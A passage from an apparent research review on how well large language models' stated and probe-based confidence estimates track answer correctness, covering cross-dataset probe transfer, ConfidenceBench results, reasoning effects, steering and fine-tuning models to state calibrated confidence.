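A probe that has learned which questions are hard for a model may rely on cues that apply only to one type of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The probes rarely had a higher AUROC than a simple score based on the model's output, so although most of their AUROCs were above 0.5, these results do not by themselves show a general signal of correctness.

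Orgad and colleagues' scoring even favoured transfer, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for a signal that reverses between datasets. A user without labels would not know to reverse it. Transfer did work between some tasks that need similar skills, such as the factual questions of TriviaQA and HotpotQA, or different tests of common sense. They conclude that the signal is specific to a skill.

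Two other studies point the same way:

- *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports that probes for unsupported statements did not transfer between text-generation tasks. Each probe may have learned peculiarities of its own task, or there may be no consistent signal to find.
- Kapoor and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). According to Xi and colleagues, they found that probes on frozen models generalise poorly and trained a separate model to predict correctness instead.

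The poor transfer may come partly from how researchers find the probe's direction, the weights it applies to the hidden state. Logistic regression adjusts these weights to fit the training examples, including any accidental patterns in them. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. If the averages are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), the direction is (0.4, −0.3), and a new state's score is its dot product with that direction.

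*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that difference-of-means probes ranked examples relatively poorly on data like their training data but transferred well. One possible reason is that the difference of means is guaranteed to have a positive inner product with any linear direction that discriminates between the classes, so it cannot point the opposite way.

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for a related judgment, whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets and computed the fixed direction from 1,200 labelled examples per dataset. They compared it with two methods trained on 2,000 examples: a small network that edits the model's hidden states, and LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights.

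| Method | Correct judgments, same dataset | Correct judgments, another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained edit of hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model directly | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The trained methods were better on the original dataset but worse than a simple prompt on a new one. Part of the fixed direction's advantage may come from how the methods were compared, because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold to the median score on unlabelled examples from the new dataset but left the trained methods unchanged. The median works because exactly half of the passages in each dataset contain the answer. If only 20% did, a median threshold would still classify half as sufficient, and at least 30% of all judgments would be wrong.

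The experiment also does not measure answer correctness or calibration. The fixed direction produces a score, and turning that score into a probability would require labelled examples.

### How a change in accuracy creates calibration error

A probe can still rank answers well on new data but give the wrong probabilities. Xi and colleagues saw this when they applied the probe trained on TriviaQA to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They scored the 70% of Qwen's answers that came with a readable stated confidence.

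| Reading on MATH-500 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 |

Of these answers, 94.4% were correct, compared with about 73% in the probe's training data. If the probe was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 55%. Qwen's stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it tends to be high, which happened to be close to the model's accuracy here.

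Suppose a probe relies on one feature of the hidden state, which is present for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 training answers are right and 300 are wrong, the feature is present for 560 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The probe then learns to output a 90% probability that an answer is right (560/620) when the feature is present and 37% (140/380) when it is absent.

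On a new dataset, the model is right 94% of the time, and the feature occurs as often as before among right answers and among wrong ones. It is present for 752 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 98% of the answers with the feature are right. Even without it, 80% are right. The probe still gives a 90% probability of being right when the feature is present and 37% when it is absent.

| Data | Accuracy | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it | ECE | AUROC |
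|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 90% | 37% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Higher accuracy, feature equally telling | 94% | 98% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Lower accuracy, feature equally telling | 20% | 50% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| More questions without the feature | 50% | 90% | 37% | 0 | 0.70 |

In the second and third rows, the feature separates right from wrong answers exactly as well as in training, so the AUROC stays the same. The probabilities are wrong because they still include the training accuracy. For the second row, adding a constant to the value of w·h + b corrects them:

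ln(0.94 / 0.06) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 2.75 − 0.85 = 1.90

This changes the reported 90% to 98% and the 37% to 80%. It doesn't change any ranking and requires only an estimate of the new accuracy.

The last row shows a different kind of change, in which the new dataset has more hard questions but answers with the feature are right as often as before, as are answers without it. Calibration holds although accuracy drops by 20 points, while the AUROC falls because the answers are more alike. A probe that reads difficulty would behave this way when only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. That may be why Xi and colleagues' probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, where accuracy was only 27%, but not on mathematics, where the same hidden-state signal seems to go with answers that are right much more often.

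In the last row, correcting for accuracy alone would lower the 90% to 80% and the 37% to 20%, raising the ECE from 0 to about 0.15. Before adjusting the probe's confidence, users therefore have to compare it with the marks on some answers from the new dataset. About 250 marked answers are enough to estimate an accuracy of 94% to within three percentage points, but checking each level of confidence separately takes more.

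## Why stated confidence departs from the hidden states, and how far training can close the gap

Most users see only the confidence that the model writes, such as "90%", and not its hidden states. In most of the comparisons so far, this number was much further from the model's accuracy than a probe's estimate was. Knowing where the number comes from helps in closing that gap.

### The number is generated text

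A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text. Suppose after "Confidence:" it gives the token "95" a probability of 0.5, "90" 0.3, "80" 0.1 and "60" 0.1. If the program takes the most probable token, the user reads 95%. The 0.5 is the probability of generating "95", not the probability that the answer is right. Averaging the four numbers, weighted by their probabilities, gives 88.5%. None of these values has to equal the option probability, the answer frequency or the accuracy.

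Next-token training does not push a model's stated confidence towards the accuracy of its answers, because the loss compares the model's prediction with the number a writer put down. If writers state 90% in four of five similar texts and 50% in the fifth, the loss is lowest when the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "50" a probability of 0.2, even if the writers are right only 60% of the time.

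Still, a model's stated confidence is not arbitrary. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces it. They replaced the answer's tokens to remove the model's access to information about its answer, then restored the original hidden state at a single position. Their results suggest that information about confidence collects at the line break just after the answer, then passes to the colon where the model writes the rating. Restoring one position did not fully reverse the effect of replacing the tokens, and they note that other mechanisms may contribute.

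### Stated confidence on ConfidenceBench

How bad the number is depends heavily on the model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They wrote the questions themselves and keep them private, so that developers cannot train on them. There are 50 questions of each kind:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
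- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- questions that a model has no way to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

The models replied with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question. The last column below gives the Brier score of someone who knows the overall accuracy in advance and states it as the probability for every answer; this column is not from the paper.

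| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
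| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models stated confidence that helped indicate whether their answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher confidence. It was underconfident in all four categories, so not every model is overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in the same generation as one of the two leaders, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether they were right.

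ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of a random guesser who always states 25%. That baseline is harsher than it looks. A guesser is wrong three times out of four, so its outcomes are easy to forecast, whereas those of a model with 67% accuracy are not. Claude Opus 4.1 fails the comparison with the guesser but clearly beats the constant for its own accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches its constant.

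Small differences in ECE mean little here, because with 200 answers, ten bins and 76% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model can have an average ECE of nearly 0.08 by chance. Refusals also affect the scores, because the researchers count each one as a random letter with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, mostly on the word-lookup questions.

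The developers of these models have since released newer ones. Outside researchers cannot probe any of them, so it is unknown whether the models' hidden states contain a better estimate than the numbers the models write.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before an answer raises the probability of the chosen letter, often too far, but evidence suggests that it improves the calibration of stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

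The two sets of factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly raises accuracy on them. Each cell below lists the non-reasoning model first.

| Models compared | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% and 73% | 0.129 and 0.042 | 0.297 and 0.195 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81% and 82% | 0.084 and 0.029 | 0.246 and 0.209 |
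| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 72% and 69% | 0.130 and 0.104 | 0.302 and 0.288 |
| Qwen3 without and with thinking | 71% and 77% | 0.207 and 0.063 | 0.403 and 0.226 |

In one example, the researchers cut off R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer each time. The answer was always the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, but the model's confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Across the datasets, the reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning went on, and their calibration worsened when the researchers removed behaviour such as exploring alternatives.

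The published tables probably contain an error, because QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking are different models but have identical values in every column. If one set is a copy, six of the 36 comparisons lack support. These may include the Qwen3 comparison, which is the best controlled because both modes use the same weights.

Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities seven models gave to their answer letters rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions and lead to confident false answers. In their own test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort, at 0.121, made no clear further difference.

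These results come from different tasks and measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues measured letter probabilities after a few prompted steps, and these depend on the argument the model has just made, whereas a stated number can reflect the alternatives the model considered along the way. *AbstentionBench* uses questions without a usable answer, while Yoon and colleagues used ordinary questions with an answer key. The claim by Yoon and colleagues is also relative, and an ECE of 0.195 on NonambigQA, though better than 0.297, is still poor. Xi and colleagues also tested reasoning models and found their stated confidence on rare facts heavily inflated.

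ECE can also fall while confidence in wrong answers rises. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, which gives an ECE of 0.30. After reasoning, it answers 80% correctly and states 93% confidence on right answers and 92% on wrong ones. The ECE drops to about 0.13, even though confidence in wrong answers rose from 90% to 92%. This effect can't explain the R1-Distill-Qwen result on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely changed, but it could matter on the harder reasoning datasets. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported mean confidence on wrong answers separately.

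### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the gap inside three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). They trained two linear probes. The first used the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked the model only to solve a problem, and predicted how often the model would succeed in 50 attempts. The second predicted the number the model would state when asked only to rate its confidence.

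Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. However, the two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions) stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a number.

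A correlation of 0.80 does not establish calibration. If a probe outputs 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 for questions with accuracies of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, the correlation is 1, but the outputs are too high by 0.25 on average. The probe shows that the hidden state helps to rank problems by difficulty, but Miao and Ungar still recalibrate its outputs against labelled questions before using them.

Two sets of weights at right angles can still carry related information. Suppose the two entries of a hidden state are always equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 but give identical outputs. When a hidden state has thousands of entries, many of them correlated, several different directions can predict the same quantity.

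Miao and Ungar anticipated this objection and compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. The strongest correlation between combinations of directions from the two sets was mostly between 0.23 and 0.36, but reached 0.40 at one layer. The two kinds of information are therefore largely separate in this model, but less so than the 0.04 implies.

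The geometry may also result from the mismatch rather than cause it. If a model's stated numbers hardly follow its accuracy, a probe for the numbers and a probe for the accuracy have to detect different features. To show that the separation causes the miscalibration, researchers would have to change the separation and measure how calibration responds.

### The result for solving and rating together

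Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt for a rating alone with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. Instead of probe weights, they used two difference-of-means directions, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity of these directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the rating-only prompt, but was negative at all layers with the combined prompt, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for confidence.

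Contamination by reasoning does not fit Miao and Ungar's prompts well. Their combined prompt tells the model to state its confidence and then solve the problem, and they took the hidden states at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any solution. The change from +0.26 to −0.63 can therefore reflect the wording of the request or the expectation of having to solve the problem, but not reasoning the model had written out. The two extremes also come from different layers. Testing for contamination by reasoning would require reading the states after the solution.

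### Steering the stated number

If a direction in the hidden states controls the stated confidence, shifting the hidden states along it should change that confidence. To find such a direction, Miao and Ungar asked the model for its confidence under 11 instructions, some of which told it to be very cautious. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, and averaged these differences over all questions. They then added a multiple α of this vector to the hidden state during generation. On maths problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 18% at α = −0.75, 45% at α = 0 and 86% at α = 0.75.

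They use this control to correct the number for each question separately:

1. The accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and isotonic regression recalibrates the estimate.
2. A curve measured on other questions gives the value of α that produces this level of stated confidence.
3. The model rates its confidence 50 times with this α, and the average is the final value.

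For example, if the probe's estimate for a maths problem is 33%, α should be about −0.4 for Llama, because its stated confidence averages 29% at α = −0.5 and 37% at α = −0.25.

| Model, on maths problems | ECE, stated | ECE, steered | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

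Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which does not match the values they list. It is large either way, but most of it may come from the labelled questions used to train the probe, recalibrate it and choose the layer. The unsteered confidence used no labels, and the comparison does not include stated confidence recalibrated on the same questions. A program that printed the probe's estimate would also be about as well calibrated as the steered model. The experiment does show that steering along a single direction strongly controls the stated confidence.

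It is less clear what that direction represents. Ratings for the same question differ mainly because the instructions differ, so the direction may partly encode an instruction to be cautious.

### A link to the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than an estimate of its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no information about the second phase. In the second, the model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

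For each confidence signal, he calculated how much better it predicted the decision than the truth:

gap = AUROC for giving the answer − AUROC for the answer being right

In the main test, four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The third signal is the option probability after temperature scaling.

| Signal | AUROC for being right | Median gap | Range of gaps |
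|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labelled classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Option probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence was much better at predicting what the model would do with its answer than whether the answer was right. The option probability predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran combined all the signals to predict correctness, stated confidence added almost nothing beyond the option probability.

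He points out that the gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer for which its stated confidence is below 80%. That number then predicts perfectly whether it answers, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it estimates correctness. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at near chance. He reports the same pattern in four reasoning models. In Gemma, the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later decision, along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for correctness.

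Kumaran interprets the confidence a model states as a sign of its readiness to commit to an answer. From behaviour, this is hard to tell apart from a mistaken estimate of correctness that guides both the stated number and the decision. In both cases, part of the number's variation is unrelated to accuracy, so rescaling can't turn it into a good estimate. This may be why recalibrated stated confidence transferred so poorly to new datasets in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

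### Writing the probe's estimate into the text

If rescaling is not enough, a model may have to learn a different number. Xi and colleagues trained models to state the estimate of their own probe, in a procedure they call probe-guided self-distillation:

1. Qwen3-14B answers 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times each, with reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe reads the hidden state before each answer and estimates the chance that it is right.
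3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, both after the answer and wherever the reasoning mentions a number for it.
4. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, checks whether the wording still fits the new number, and the researchers keep one suitable reply per question.
5. They fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these replies.

One question asked for the first British city to be European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with 85% confidence, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%. The procedure changes only the confidence, even when the answer is wrong, so the training text became "York, 66".

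After training, the model needs no probe. The table compares it with several alternatives, and the new datasets are EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Source of stated confidence, Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | Brier score, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.71 | 0.236 |
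| Fine-tuned, numbers unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.72 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.75 | 0.220 |
| Fine-tuned on answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.75 | 0.222 |
| Fine-tuned on probe estimates | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.78 | 0.147 |
| Fine-tuned on probe estimates, averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.79 | 0.141 |

On the three new datasets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 for Qwen and from 0.634 to 0.140 for Ministral-3-8B. The stated confidence was still not quite as well calibrated as the probe, which had an ECE of 0.062 for Qwen on those datasets.

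The third row is the most useful control. The model there was fine-tuned on replies with their original numbers and stayed almost as overconfident as before, so the improvement comes from the new numbers rather than from fine-tuning itself. The improvement is also more than a change of scale, because the AUROC rose too.

Some defects remain after fine-tuning. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should add up to no more than 1. When the researchers asked for confidence in several such answers to one question, the values added up to 2.29 on average for the original model and 1.38 for the fine-tuned model.

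### Why the less accurate labels worked better

The fourth row of the table shows a model trained on "measured accuracy", the share of the 20 attempts at a question that were right. On new datasets, its ECE was twice that of the model trained on probe estimates. This is puzzling because measured accuracy was closer to the truth. Based on ten attempts, its typical error was 0.077, against 0.187 for the average of ten probe estimates.

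The labels differ in how they rank the questions and in how extreme their values are. To separate these differences, Xi and colleagues trained two more models, each on labels that combined the ranking from one source with the values from the other.

| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Measured accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
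| Probe | Measured accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The probe's less extreme values helped only on TriviaQA, while its ranking accounted for most of the improvement on new datasets. Measured by the Brier score, 92% of the ranking's benefit came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly. On these questions, the model that learned from measured accuracy stated 29% confidence on average, compared with 18% for the model with the probe's ranking and the same set of values.

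Their explanation is that a model can learn the probe's ranking because the probe reads it from the hidden states, whereas measured accuracy also depends on things the hidden states do not encode, which the model can only memorise question by question. In support of this, the models reproduced their training labels more closely when the ranking came from the probe. For the two unmixed sets of labels, the correlation was 0.92 with the probe's ranking and 0.86 with the ranking from measured accuracy. Xi and colleagues say that this is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation also requires the base model, which they fine-tuned, to represent questions in much the same way as the post-trained model that the probe read.

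### Training on right and wrong answers alone

Other methods use no probe. ConfTuner, which Xi and colleagues also tested, trains the model's stated confidence directly on whether each answer was right. Its loss is a form of the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Training therefore needs no advance estimate of the model's accuracy on each question, because the loss over many right and wrong answers moves the stated confidence towards that accuracy.

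ConfTuner started from the post-trained model, so the fairest comparison is with a version of self-distillation that did the same.

| Method, from the post-trained Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | Brier score, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe estimates | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.77 | 0.154 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.82 | 0.136 |

On new datasets, the difference in ECE was within the margin of error, and ConfTuner was better on the other two measures. It did this in a single run, without access to a probe. However, its replies are less consistent because it trains only the final number. A reply may include "maybe around 60%" in its reasoning and then end with 20. Among replies with a number in both places, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after self-distillation.

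Reinforcement learning can use the same idea. RLCR (2025) adds a Brier term to the usual reward for right answers. When Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, the average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps. This may be because such training relies on differences between sampled replies, and has little to work with if nearly all of them state a similar number. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so the result is weak evidence against the method. Sarfati and colleagues' maths model, trained to state calibrated confidence, did almost as well as its probe.

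### Results on multiple-choice questions

Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on their MMLU questions, shuffling the answer options for each training reply. All the fine-tuned models answered about 84% of the questions correctly, so differences in their ECE come from their stated confidence.

| Stated confidence of Qwen3-14B | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.085 | 0.73 | 0.127 |
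| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.109 | 0.78 | 0.130 |
| Fine-tuned on probe estimates | 0.023 | 0.85 | 0.058 |

Training on labels from measured accuracy made ECE slightly worse. Lucky guesses make these labels less reliable on multiple-choice questions, but they were still much closer to the true accuracy than the probe's estimates, so noise does not explain the result. The resulting model was also unstable: its stated confidence typically varied by 20 points when it answered the same question in the same order several times, compared with 9 points for the model trained on the probe's estimates.

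The fine-tuned model inherited the probe's overconfidence in repeated wrong answers. When it gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, it stated 69% confidence on average, although only 6% of the answers in this group were right. The original model stated 89% on such questions, so training reduced the overconfidence, but most of it remained. Training on labels from measured accuracy lowered the average only slightly further, to 65%.

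On the MATH-500 problems, by contrast, the fine-tuned model was much better calibrated than the probe, whose ECE was about 0.40. The model trained on the probe's TriviaQA estimates stated confidence with an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.081 and 0.72 for the model trained on unchanged numbers. The model trained on the probe's estimates had evidently learned something more general than their exact values.

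### What caused the distortion

The success of these methods rules out the explanation that generated text cannot carry a calibrated estimate. It also fits the account of stated confidence as imitation, in which a model trained on text with inflated confidence learns to state inflated confidence. The same base model had an ECE of 0.522 or 0.113 on new datasets, depending mainly on the numbers in its training replies.

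That does not show how the original model acquired its habit. Xi and colleagues point out that rewards for right answers give a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, but they did not compare the same model's stated confidence before and after reward training. Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence was poorly calibrated in base models too, so post-training can't be the only cause, although they describe the problem as worse in post-trained models.

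The results are also weaker evidence than they seem that the model already had a good estimate and failed to express it. A fine-tuned model may have learned to use information already in its hidden states. It may equally have learned from 10,000 examples which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers, as the text reader of Xiao and colleagues did for models whose hidden states it had no access to. ConfTuner's result fits both explanations, because training on right and wrong answers can both change how a model uses its hidden states and teach it new patterns.

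Fine-tuning an unrelated model on the same questions, answers and probe estimates could help separate the two explanations. If that model predicted Qwen's accuracy on new datasets as well as Qwen does, the useful information would be available from the text. If it did clearly worse, that would suggest Qwen's estimate depends on its own hidden states.
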